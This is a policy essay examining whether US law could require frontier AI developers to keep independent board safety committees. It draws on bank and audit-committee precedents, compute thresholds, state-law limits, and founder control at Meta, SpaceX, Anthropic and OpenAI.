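No enacted US law appears to require a frontier developer to have an AI safety committee. California's SB 53 comes closest among the state laws, but it lets developers leave safety to executives. Federal audit committee rules apply to publicly listed developers, but only for their accounts. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, although its signatories accept that turning the four layers into law may make sense over time.

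It is less certain whether any pending bill would require a safety committee, because legislators have introduced so many bills. The better-known federal proposals take other approaches. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have developers submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing program but would not reorganize their boards. A less prominent state bill could still contain a committee requirement.

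Congress is unlikely to change this soon. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Any federal bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, four weeks before the target date for the companies' committees to meet. For now, the closest thing to a legal duty is OpenAI's memorandum with California, which covers only OpenAI and exists because OpenAI needed the state's cooperation.

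## Which AI companies could a statutory mandate reach?

A mandate that worked through the stock exchanges, as Rule 10A-3 does, would now reach every leading American developer except OpenAI. A year ago it would also have missed Anthropic and xAI. Listing is an unreliable basis for a safety law because companies choose whether to list, and the choice rarely depends on how dangerous their models are.

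### Who is listed in December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Its IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft have been listed for more than a decade.

OpenAI sent the SEC a confidential draft of its listing documents in June but had not decided when to go public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). It was apparently still unlisted in early December.

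Rule 10A-3 applies to only some Chinese developers. It covers Alibaba and Baidu because they have shares listed in New York as well as Hong Kong. It doesn't cover Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed only in Hong Kong, in January 2026, or DeepSeek, which has always been private.

Anthropic must now have an audit committee for its accounts, which it can phase in over its first year. It is less clear whether its directors have a say over its models. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who had not seen any explicit mandate for Anthropic's board to decide on model releases.

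A listed company could also escape the mandate by going private. If a buyout firm bought all of Calder's shares and delisted it, the federal audit committee requirement would end, unless Calder still had listed bonds. Few buyers could afford to do this with Anthropic, which was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in October, according to the Chinese business site 钛媒体's *Anthropic巨亏背后，藏着行业什么秘密？*. A developer could more easily move its model business into a separate private company and license the models back, so a mandate based on listing would need a rule against that.

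### Banks need a committee even if they are private

Congress has already required board committees at unlisted companies. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA) requires audit committees at insured banks above a certain size, whoever owns them. This obligation comes with deposit insurance, which a bank can hardly do without, so a bank can't avoid the requirement by staying private.

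Congress set a minimum threshold of $150 million in assets and let the FDIC, the agency that insures deposits, choose a higher one. The current thresholds took effect on 1 January 2026, under the FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*.

| Bank's total assets | Audit committee that federal banking law requires |
|---|---|
| Less than $1 billion | None |
| $1 billion to just under $5 billion | Outside directors only, most of them independent of management |
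| $5 billion or more | Outside directors only, all of them independent of management |
| More than $5 billion | In addition, members with banking or financial expertise, access to the committee's own lawyers, and no large customers as members |

A bank in the second row can get permission for a committee without an independent majority if it has struggled to find enough competent outside directors, a problem small rural banks have often reported. The independence test is also less strict than the one in Rule 10A-3. A director can earn up to $120,000 a year from the bank for advice and other services before the payments count against them, whereas Calder's engineering professor would fail the listed-company test for receiving $5,000.

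The bank law is in one respect a better precedent for AI than Sarbanes-Oxley, because it mainly protects outsiders, as an AI safety committee would. The FDIC wants sound financial management at the banks that pose the greatest risk to the deposit insurance fund, which repays depositors when a bank fails. Losses to the fund fall largely on people who own no shares in the failed bank.

A size threshold works well for banks because the industry's assets are so concentrated. When the FDIC first set the threshold at $500 million in 1993, it covered about 1,000 of 14,000 institutions, but these held 75 percent of the industry's assets. The new $1 billion threshold exempts about 780 previously covered institutions and still covers about 1,000, which hold 95 percent of the assets. Frontier AI is even more concentrated, but there is no measure of risk for AI companies as well established as a bank's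 balance sheet.

An AI law would also need to tie its mandate to something developers can't do without, as banks can't do without deposit insurance. A license to release the most capable models would work, and access to government contracts or a limit on legal liability might too. A license would give the government the most leverage, but deciding each application could take longer than developers now take between releases. A direct duty to have a safety committee, backed by fines, would be simpler.

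### A committee far from the AI unit

Rule 10A-3 puts the audit committee on the listed company's own board. A safety committee at that level would work at Anthropic, where nearly everything the company does involves its models. But at SpaceX, the Starlink satellite internet business produced 85 percent of the group's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, according to 钛媒体. Alphabet's directors oversee search, advertising, YouTube and self-driving cars. A warning about a model might have to pass through several layers of executives before it reached either board.

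Under the banking rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and definitions*, a parent company's audit committee can serve in place of a bank's only if the group's insured banks hold at least 75 percent of the parent's assets and the parent provides comparable oversight. A bank with $5 billion or more in assets also needs one of the two best ratings from its supervisors. If the bank has more than $9 billion, the regulator can withdraw permission when the arrangement puts the insurance fund at significant risk.

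If an AI subsidiary held $60 billion of a group's $400 billion in assets, its 15 percent share would require it to have its own committee. The committee's directors would then be much closer to the people who test the models. But an AI unit may be only a division with no board of its own, so the law would have to make the group set up a separate company. The parent would elect that company's directors and could replace any who delayed a profitable release. To make such dismissals harder, the law could require the parent's independent directors to approve them and publish the reasons.

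### Revenue, computing power or capability?

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The law's heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Counting affiliates keeps a large group from avoiding these duties by putting its model business in a small subsidiary.

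A common estimate of training compute is six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token (a word or fragment of one) in the training data. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act, though V3 was among the best openly available models when it came out.

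The table shows whether the main developers meet SB 53's two thresholds, whether they are publicly listed, and how capable their models are. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so the fourth column is partly guesswork. The last column is based on the assumption that the law would cover models about as capable as the best now on sale.

| Company | Listed in the US? | Revenue over $500 million? | Any model over 10²⁶ operations? | Frontier capability? |
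|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Alphabet | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| SpaceX | Yes | Yes, for the whole group | Probably | Depends on where the line is |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Not public | Depends on where the line is |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not public | Depends on where the line is |
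| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | Not public | Depends on where the line is |
| DeepSeek | No | Not public | Not V3, and later models are unclear | Depends on where the line is |
| A new private lab with $2 billion from investors | No | No | Perhaps | Unknown until someone tests its models |

Anthropic is only "probably" over the compute threshold because it disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that this figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replies there that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

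Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains one model above the compute threshold, which would be enough to require a committee. But if the law limited the committee's work to models above the threshold, the directors would have no duty to review most of this year's Claude releases. A mandate should cover all of a developer's advanced models once any one of them exceeds the threshold.

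Anthropic wants a lower compute threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that relying on the higher figure alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The proposal is harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden rivals because McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, since he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

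David Sacks sees a burden on smaller companies. In October he argued that a bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November he put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic's disclosure a few days later suggests that the gap is much smaller for many frontier models.

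But Sacks is right that a fixed threshold will catch more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The number of companies would be smaller, since each big developer trains several models.

Cheaper computing is a reason to raise the threshold over time, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Nesov guesses that this year's improvements let a developer match a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations with about a third as many. The FDIC's thresholds are easier to update. They now rise automatically with inflation, normally every two years, because inflation makes a bank look larger without making it riskier. No such index exists for AI, so an agency would have to use its judgment, and it might update the threshold too rarely, as the FDIC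 did when it left its basic threshold unchanged for more than 30 years.

Spending is probably a better trigger for a committee than revenue or compute. ARI, a group that advocates for AI regulation, proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* to cover any developer that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending threshold would not exclude any of the leading developers. You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Even if only a tenth of that went to training, the company spent nearly ten times the yearly threshold in one quarter.

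ARI's test requires both high spending and a model above 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover a company that spent billions on many efficient models below that threshold. A revenue test would not cover a new lab that spent investors' money on a dangerous model before selling anything. Anthropic, for example, spent $433 million on computing in 2023, when its revenue was still far below SB 53's $500 million threshold.

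Capability is closest to what the law is meant to control, and ARI wants the regulator to move eventually to a definition based on it. But a developer learns what a model can do only during or after training, and finding and appointing independent directors takes months. A committee triggered by capability would therefore often be formed after the release it was supposed to review. Developers know their spending plans in advance, so a law could require a committee once training spending passed $100 million, and then use capability tests to decide which releases the committee must examine closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly recommends using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and combining it with other measures.

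### Can a state tell a Delaware company how to run its board?

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among its directors, managers and shareholders. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, including Anthropic and Alphabet, though both have their headquarters in California.

Congress can override state company law. Sarbanes-Oxley did so for listed companies, and the 1991 law did so for insured banks, including those with state charters. But the statute has to be explicit. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholder voting rights because Congress had not given the agency that power. A federal AI law should therefore require the committee itself or clearly authorize an agency to require it, rather than leave the agency to derive the requirement from a general duty to manage risk.

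A state would have a harder time imposing a mandate on companies incorporated elsewhere. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), Delaware's supreme court refused to apply a California law that would have given some shareholders of a Delaware company a separate vote on a merger. In 2018 California passed a law requiring women on the boards of listed companies based in the state, wherever they were incorporated. A state judge struck it down in 2022 for violating the state constitution's guarantee of equal protection, so the ruling did not settle whether a state can regulate the internal affairs of companies incorporated elsewhere.

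California would have a better chance if it regulated the release of models instead of the companies that develop them. It could bar anyone from offering a covered model in the state unless an independent board committee had reviewed it. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised most of the animals. A developer would reply that pen size affects the pigs, while a rule about directors is only a disguised way to regulate a company's internal affairs. Courts could accept that argument, so a state that wanted certainty might let developers use an independent body other than a board committee.

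Most states require large insurance companies, including private ones, to have audit committees, with more independent members as premium income rises. Insurers need a state license to do business, so these rules are a close precedent for tying a committee to a license.

Delaware could also require safety committees under its own company law, but a developer could reincorporate elsewhere, as SpaceX did when it moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Congress could also bar states from imposing such requirements at all. ARI's proposal would instead let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum.

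### Developers abroad and open-weight models

A law could require foreign developers to have a safety committee as a condition of selling access to their models in the United States, and forbid American cloud companies to host the service of any developer that refused. It should accept an equivalent body under foreign company law, as the SEC did for Japan's statutory auditors. Checking whether the directors of a company in Hangzhou are really independent would be much harder than imposing the requirement, and the Chinese government might not let American officials investigate.

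Developers of open-weight models are harder to reach. They publish the trained parameters, known as weights, so that anyone can download and run the models. DeepSeek's models can spread in the United States even if the company has no office or customers there. The law could stop a site such as Hugging Face from hosting weights from a developer without a committee, but users could get copies elsewhere. It could also require American companies that build products with these models to have committees. Their directors could review those products but would have no control over the original release.

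A statutory mandate can reach an American company that publishes its models' weights, but that company's safety committee needs to finish its review before publication, because nobody can recall the weights afterward. If OpenAI's committee finds a problem in a model that customers use through OpenAI's servers, the company can switch it off even after release.

Developers will object that a mandate would burden American companies but not some of their Chinese rivals. The direct cost is a weak reason to object, since even a committee costing $5 million a year would add only about one eight-thousandth to what Anthropic now spends on computing. Delaying a release could cost much more, particularly if a rival released a similar model in the meantime, so the objection is stronger against a power to block releases than against a duty to have a committee.

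## What can independent directors do when founders hold the votes?

A law can require independent directors on a safety committee, but shareholders still elect them, and at Meta and SpaceX one founder has enough votes to elect the whole board. Independent directors there can ask questions, withhold their approval and resign in public, but they can't stay if the founder wants them gone.

### How 13 percent of the shares can carry 60 percent of the votes

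A company with dual-class shares gives some holders, usually founders, more votes per share than others. Suppose Calder Pumps has 100 million shares. Its founder owns 13 million Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 87 million Class A shares with one vote each.

founder's share of the votes = (13 × 10) ÷ (13 × 10 + 87) = 130 ÷ 217 ≈ 60 percent

The founder bears 13 percent of any fall in Calder's value but decides every ordinary vote alone. If the shares the founder sells become one-vote shares, as they usually do, the founder keeps a majority of the votes until their stake falls to about 9.1 percent.

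Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is in almost exactly this position, with about 13 percent of the shares and 60 percent of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). Such structures have become common. In 2025, 41 percent of companies going public in the US had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

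### What the controlled-company exemption waives

The NYSE and Nasdaq call a listed company "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. According to FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence*, such a company doesn't need a majority of independent directors on its board, and independent directors don't have to control nominations or executives' pay.

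Nasdaq's reason is that majority shareholders, as owners, have a right to choose directors and decide matters such as pay. That makes sense for a parent company that owns 80 percent of a subsidiary's shares, but less sense for a founder who owns 13 percent.

The audit committee rule still applies when founders hold the votes, because it comes from federal law, which the exchanges can't waive. The exchanges don't treat a large shareholding by itself as a bar to independence, but the federal test excludes anyone who controls the company, so a controlling founder can't sit on the committee.

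Nasdaq's 2003 rules also required the audit committee, or a comparable body of the board, to approve deals between a company and its insiders. This power is useful when a company's founder owns other businesses. If the founder of an AI developer tried to move its models into a private company the founder owned, the committee would have to review the deal.

### What the founder can do about a stubborn committee

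Suppose Calder's audit committee backs the auditor and makes the finance chief take the $4 million of early sales out of the accounts. The founder can't join the committee or overrule it. But Delaware law normally lets whoever holds a majority of the votes remove a director at any time without giving a reason, unless the directors serve staggered terms. The founder could replace all three members with people who also pass the independence test.

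Publicity is probably the directors' most effective tool. If a director resigns over a disagreement that an executive knows about, SEC rules require the company to describe the disagreement within four business days. If the founder votes the director out without stating a cause, the company has to report only the departure and its date. A director who expects to be dismissed should therefore consider resigning first.

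Courts can sometimes help independent directors too. Conrad Black controlled the newspaper publisher Hollinger International through a holding company that had about 30 percent of the equity and 73 percent of the votes. Hollinger's audit committee approved large fees to Black's private company for years, and a special committee of directors later criticized it for questioning the fees so little. But in 2004, when the holding company used its votes to abolish another committee that stood in the way of a sale Black had arranged, a Delaware judge struck down the change and blocked the sale.

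That ruling protected the other shareholders from a controlling owner who had broken an agreement with the company. I doubt it would help a safety committee much, because a founder who replaces directors to release a model sooner may be acting in every shareholder's financial interest.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta qualifies for the exemption but still has a mostly independent board, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control*. A 2024 study cited in the article found that insiders held a majority of board seats at only 3 to 4 percent of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares.

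Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of its votes, according to its recent annual reports, but neither has a majority alone. Nasdaq counts shareholders as a group only if they have publicly filed notice that they are acting together. Alphabet doesn't appear to use Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies, and most of its directors are independent.

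SpaceX gives independent directors the least protection of the three. Before the June offering, Elon Musk held 93.6 percent of the ten-vote Class B shares and 85.1 percent of all votes (investingLive (2026)). The company expected him to keep more than 82 percent afterward (JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026)). His Class B shares alone elect a majority of the board, and SpaceX's *S-1/A* states that the company intends to use the exemptions.

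SpaceX's board also can't fire the chief executive, the usual last resort. Only a vote of the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman (Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*). If a safety committee there believed he was ignoring a serious danger, it would have to persuade him, go public or go to a regulator.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

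Anthropic splits control between its seven co-founders and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The trust holds another special share, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The founders' votes decide the other three seats.

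The Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote however little the founders own, unlike the ten-vote shares at Calder. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders together hold about 10 percent of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent and the same voting power. Four of the seven have to agree on how to vote the share. If they can't, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary Class A shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

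According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They own no shares in Anthropic. But the founders helped select the first trustees, which law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker could raise questions about how independent the trustees are.

In late October, four of the trust's five seats were held by a global health executive, a foreign policy expert, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, because the trustees could probably tell whether a director was asking serious questions but would need help judging the answers.

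Under Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If they object to a release, they have to work through the directors they elect. That takes time, and the trust has been slow to fill seats. One director it had elected resigned in May, and by early October it had not named a replacement. As a result, the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

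Anthropic uses the controlled-company exemption, which it qualifies for through the trust's power over the board rather than the founders' votes (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). The exemption allowed Anthropic to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. Nominating committees commonly recommend who sits on a board's other committees, so she could influence who sits on the safety and risk committee. In October that committee had two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust appointed Narasimhan, and loops infers that it also appointed Liddell. If so, the founders can't vote either of them out, which is an advantage over the committees at Meta and SpaceX.

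### Can the founders get around the trust?

Before Anthropic went public, a supermajority of its investors could end the trust arrangement, according to a paper described in Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust under the new arrangement. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain protections.

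The trust's independence therefore depends partly on whether employees would side with it against the founders. They might, since many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. But employees own shares too, and in the best-known test of a similar arrangement, the staff sided with the chief executive.

It is hard to be more precise about Anthropic's trust. In late October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reported that its terms were still undisclosed. A law that relied on a trust to choose a safety committee should require the company to publish the trust's terms, including who can change them.

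### OpenAI's board had the power and lost

The OpenAI Foundation owns only 26 percent of the company's equity, but its power over every seat on the company's board gives it more formal control than Anthropic's trust has. That control is weaker because the foundation's board overlaps with the company's, so many of the foundation's directors would be overseeing themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is only an observer on the company's board, as is Zico Kolter.

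If OpenAI's structure gets in the way of a stock market listing, a critic quoted in Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask state officials to modify their 2025 agreement.

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business, and no investor could vote its members out. On 17 November 2023, the board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

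An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode can't tell us what happens when directors stop a dangerous release. But it shows that legal control of a company gives directors much less power if all the staff can leave for other jobs. A rule against removing directors would not have saved that board, because nobody formally removed it. The directors gave way because OpenAI might have lost almost all its employees.

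A statutory safety committee might resist pressure better. If the law had barred releasing a model until the committee reviewed it, employees could not have forced its release by making the directors resign, and Microsoft would have had to follow the same law.

### Does founder control make company accounts worse?

The evidence on reporting quality is mixed. Francis, Schipper and Vincent (2005) found that share prices responded less to reported earnings at American dual-class companies than at others, which suggests investors trusted those earnings less. But Wang (2006) found better earnings quality at large American companies with founding-family ownership.

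One plausible explanation is that ownership and votes have opposite effects. A family that owns a third of a company loses a lot if the accounts turn out to be false. A founder with 60 percent of the votes and 13 percent of the shares loses less and is just as hard to remove.

The most direct evidence on audit committees comes from Jaggi and Leung (2007), who found less earnings management at Hong Kong companies with an audit committee, though the benefit was significantly smaller where family members dominated the board. Companies there had chosen whether to have a committee, so the comparison can't show that the committees caused the difference. Still, the result is what one would expect if a committee's independence depends on who else sits on the board and who appointed them.

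Dual-class shares have not obviously hurt investors. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while single-class technology companies have trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may arise because founders with the most promising companies can demand the most votes. Good returns are also not evidence that a founder will listen to a warning about safety.

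### Making directors harder to replace

The usual remedy for dual-class shares is an expiry date on the extra votes. CII (2026), an association of large investors, recommended in a letter to SpaceX that these votes end within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. SpaceX's extra votes have no time limit. But seven years is a very long time in AI, and an expiry date would give control to ordinary shareholders, who may want a release as much as the founder does.

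Other remedies protect the directors themselves.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What a founder could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms, with removal only for cause | Dismissal during a dispute | Choose agreeable members and not renew the others |
| A single long term | Members going easy to win another term | Choose agreeable members at the start |
| A separate vote by the other shareholders | Members whom only the founder wants | Count on shareholders who also favor speed |
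| Appointment by a trust or public agency | The founder choosing the members | Control what they learn about the models |
| A delay on the disputed release after a dismissal | Dismissal as a way to get a model out | Dismiss them and wait |

Britain already uses a version of the separate vote. Since 2014, independent directors at many companies with a controlling shareholder have needed the support of both the full body of shareholders and the shareholders other than the controller. If the other shareholders refuse, the company can wait 90 days and hold a second vote of all shareholders, including the controller. The rule delays and embarrasses controlling shareholders, but they can still get their candidate elected.

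For AI safety, appointment by someone other than the founder seems the most valuable of these. It works best with protected terms, because otherwise the founder can remove the appointees. Protected terms alone would mostly protect people the founder chose. A public agency could approve or reject a company's candidates instead of picking the members itself, which would leave the company to find people who understand its models.

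Protected directors still depend on unprotected employees for information. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive appointed the internal group that advised on model risks, while the board relied on that group to check the chief executive. Caputo proposes that the board ratify the group's members, protect them from dismissal and pay for their work from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. The proposal is based on the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and whose budget doesn't need Congress's approval.

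Fourteen years would be too long for a safety committee, since a member's technical knowledge could be out of date within two or three years. Protection also makes a lazy or foolish member harder to remove. A three-year term would limit the damage, and the law could count missed meetings and undisclosed payments as cause for dismissal, but not disagreement over a release.

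## Should AI safety go to the audit committee or to a committee of its own?

A law that protects a developer's directors from dismissal must also specify which of them will oversee the models. The EU's code of practice lets a developer assign this to an existing risk or audit committee. This is cheaper because a listed company's audit committee already has advisers, a budget and a complaints channel. A separate committee is probably better for a frontier developer, mainly because audit committees are short of time and technical knowledge. But the record of compulsory risk committees at banks gives little reason to expect that a new committee alone will make a company safer.

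### How audit committees got their other jobs

Since 2004 the NYSE has required audit committees to discuss the company's policies for assessing and managing risk. Managers still handle the risks, and another committee can do most of the oversight if the audit committee reviews the arrangements in general terms.

Boards have sent many new risks to the audit committee because nobody else was responsible for them. For *Redefining Perceived Boundaries*, Cunningham, Stein and colleagues interviewed 29 audit committee members about cybersecurity, company-wide risk management, and environmental and social reporting. The committees took on the new area in 54 percent of cases, shared it with another committee in 8 percent and left it to others in 38 percent. McDonald's, for example, gave its audit committee both cybersecurity and company-wide risk, while the audit committee at Tyson Foods kept to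 its core work.

Some audit committees wanted the extra work and others did not. *The Audit Committee's Expanding Role* (Herbold, 2025) quotes one member as telling researchers that "the audit committee is the kitchen sink". Committees that wanted a new duty tended to seek training in it, while reluctant ones more often relied on what their members already knew.

Cybersecurity has become routine work for audit committees. In a 2025 survey by Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, an accounting industry group, 62 percent of audit committees had the main responsibility for it, according to Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI*. Accounting Today's *Audit committees eye cybersecurity, risk management* reported that 71 percent of respondents had the subject on their agenda every quarter.

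AI governance is now among audit committees' top three priorities, according to Deloitte's latest survey, the *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, but 82 percent of respondents called their own oversight of it emerging or limited. Seventy percent thought technology, including AI, was the skill their committee most needed. Most respondents oversee companies that buy AI rather than train it, so their task is easier than the one a frontier developer's directors would face.

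### Does the extra work harm the accounts?

Ashraf, Choudhary and Jaggi (2024), in *Are Audit Committees Overloaded?*, measured audit committees' duties from the charters that list them. Companies restated their accounts more often when the charter put more emphasis on overseeing financial risk management, and less often when it put more emphasis on internal controls. The link between risk duties and restatements was weaker on committees with more members and stronger where the members also sat on several other boards.

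An earlier draft, *The scope of audit committee oversight and financial reporting reliability*, used charters from 2000 to 2006 and found that longer ones were associated with fewer restatements, even among the longest charters. So a long list of duties may do no harm if they concern the accounts, and any harm may come from unrelated work that distracts the members.

The studies can't fully rule out another explanation. A company with complicated hedging has more reason to give its audit committee risk duties and also more ways to get its accounts wrong. The researchers reweighted their sample to make the companies more alike, but that only adjusts for differences they could measure.

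Banks offer a better test, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required some of them to move risk oversight out of the audit committee. *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality* (Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson, 2021) compared 23 banks that had to split a joint audit and risk committee with 22 that already had separate committees. It examined loan loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. Managers have wide discretion over this figure, so the researchers estimated the part that the bank's circumstances did not explain, much as Klein did with abnormal accruals.

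At the banks that had to split, the unexplained part fell by 0.22 percent of total loans relative to the other banks, a large change given that the average was 0.26 percent. Audit committee members at these banks also became less busy, especially with other committees of the same bank, which fits the idea that they had more time for the accounts.

However, the improvement came from banks that had been setting aside too much, not from banks that had been hiding losses. The study also counts 2010 as the start of the new system, although banks had until 2015 to comply, so some of the improvement may have come before the committees split. Because the sample is only 45 banks, the result only suggests that a separate committee helps the audit committee do its job, and it doesn't show whether the new committee does its own job well.

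### Where large companies put AI

Large companies have no settled answer. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reviewed what the S&P 100 companies told shareholders in 2025. Only 54 percent disclosed that the board oversaw AI. Of those, 63 percent named a committee and 37 percent left it to the full board.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, 48 percent of Fortune 100 companies disclosed AI as a focus of board oversight in 2025, up from 16 percent a year earlier, and four in ten had assigned AI oversight to at least one committee, up from one in ten.

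The audit committee is the most common choice, with 44 percent of the committee assignments in EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025). The rest are spread over risk, technology, compliance, nominating and other committees. EY also found that boards more often write AI into a committee's charter when they assign it to a committee other than audit. This is a small reason for caution about defaulting to audit, because a duty that isn't in the charter is easier to drop when the agenda is full.

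Assigning AI safety to a committee does not in itself require its members to know anything about the technology. In 2022 the SEC proposed that companies disclose which of their directors had expertise in cybersecurity, much as they already disclose whether the audit committee has a financial expert. The final rule, adopted in July 2023, left this out. It requires companies to describe the board's oversight of cybersecurity risks, name any board committee responsible and describe the relevant expertise of their managers. The SEC reasoned that security is largely managers' work, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee it without being specialists.

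Relying on directors' general experience is reasonable at a retailer, where they can hire a security firm to compare the company's defenses with published standards. The case is weaker at a frontier developer, because there are few agreed standards for testing a new model, so directors who rely entirely on general experience would have trouble telling a good test from a bad one.

In 2026, 37 percent of S&P 500 companies reported having a director with AI experience, up from 11 percent four years earlier, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). But these directors made up only 5 percent of S&P 500 directors, and someone who has run a company that bought AI software may not know how to evaluate a model.

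### The compulsory risk committees at banks

The closest test of a separate committee is section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act. It required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors. Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) lists the main requirements for a bank's risk committee. The committee has to be separate from other committees, have an independent chair and meet at least once a quarter. Every member should understand risk management, and at least one should be an expert with experience in it. Banks with $50 billion or more in assets also had to appoint a chief risk officer, who reports to both the chief executive and the committee.

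This is almost the reverse of the audit committee mandate.

| | Audit committee under Sarbanes-Oxley | Risk committee under Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Every member | The chair |
| Expertise | The company discloses whether it has an expert | At least one expert is compulsory |
| Link to management | None specified beyond the complaints channel and power over the auditor | At the largest banks, a chief risk officer reports to the committee |

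The bank rule doesn't seem to have reduced risk, though we might have expected it to work fairly well, since the evidence on audit committees is better for expertise than for full independence.

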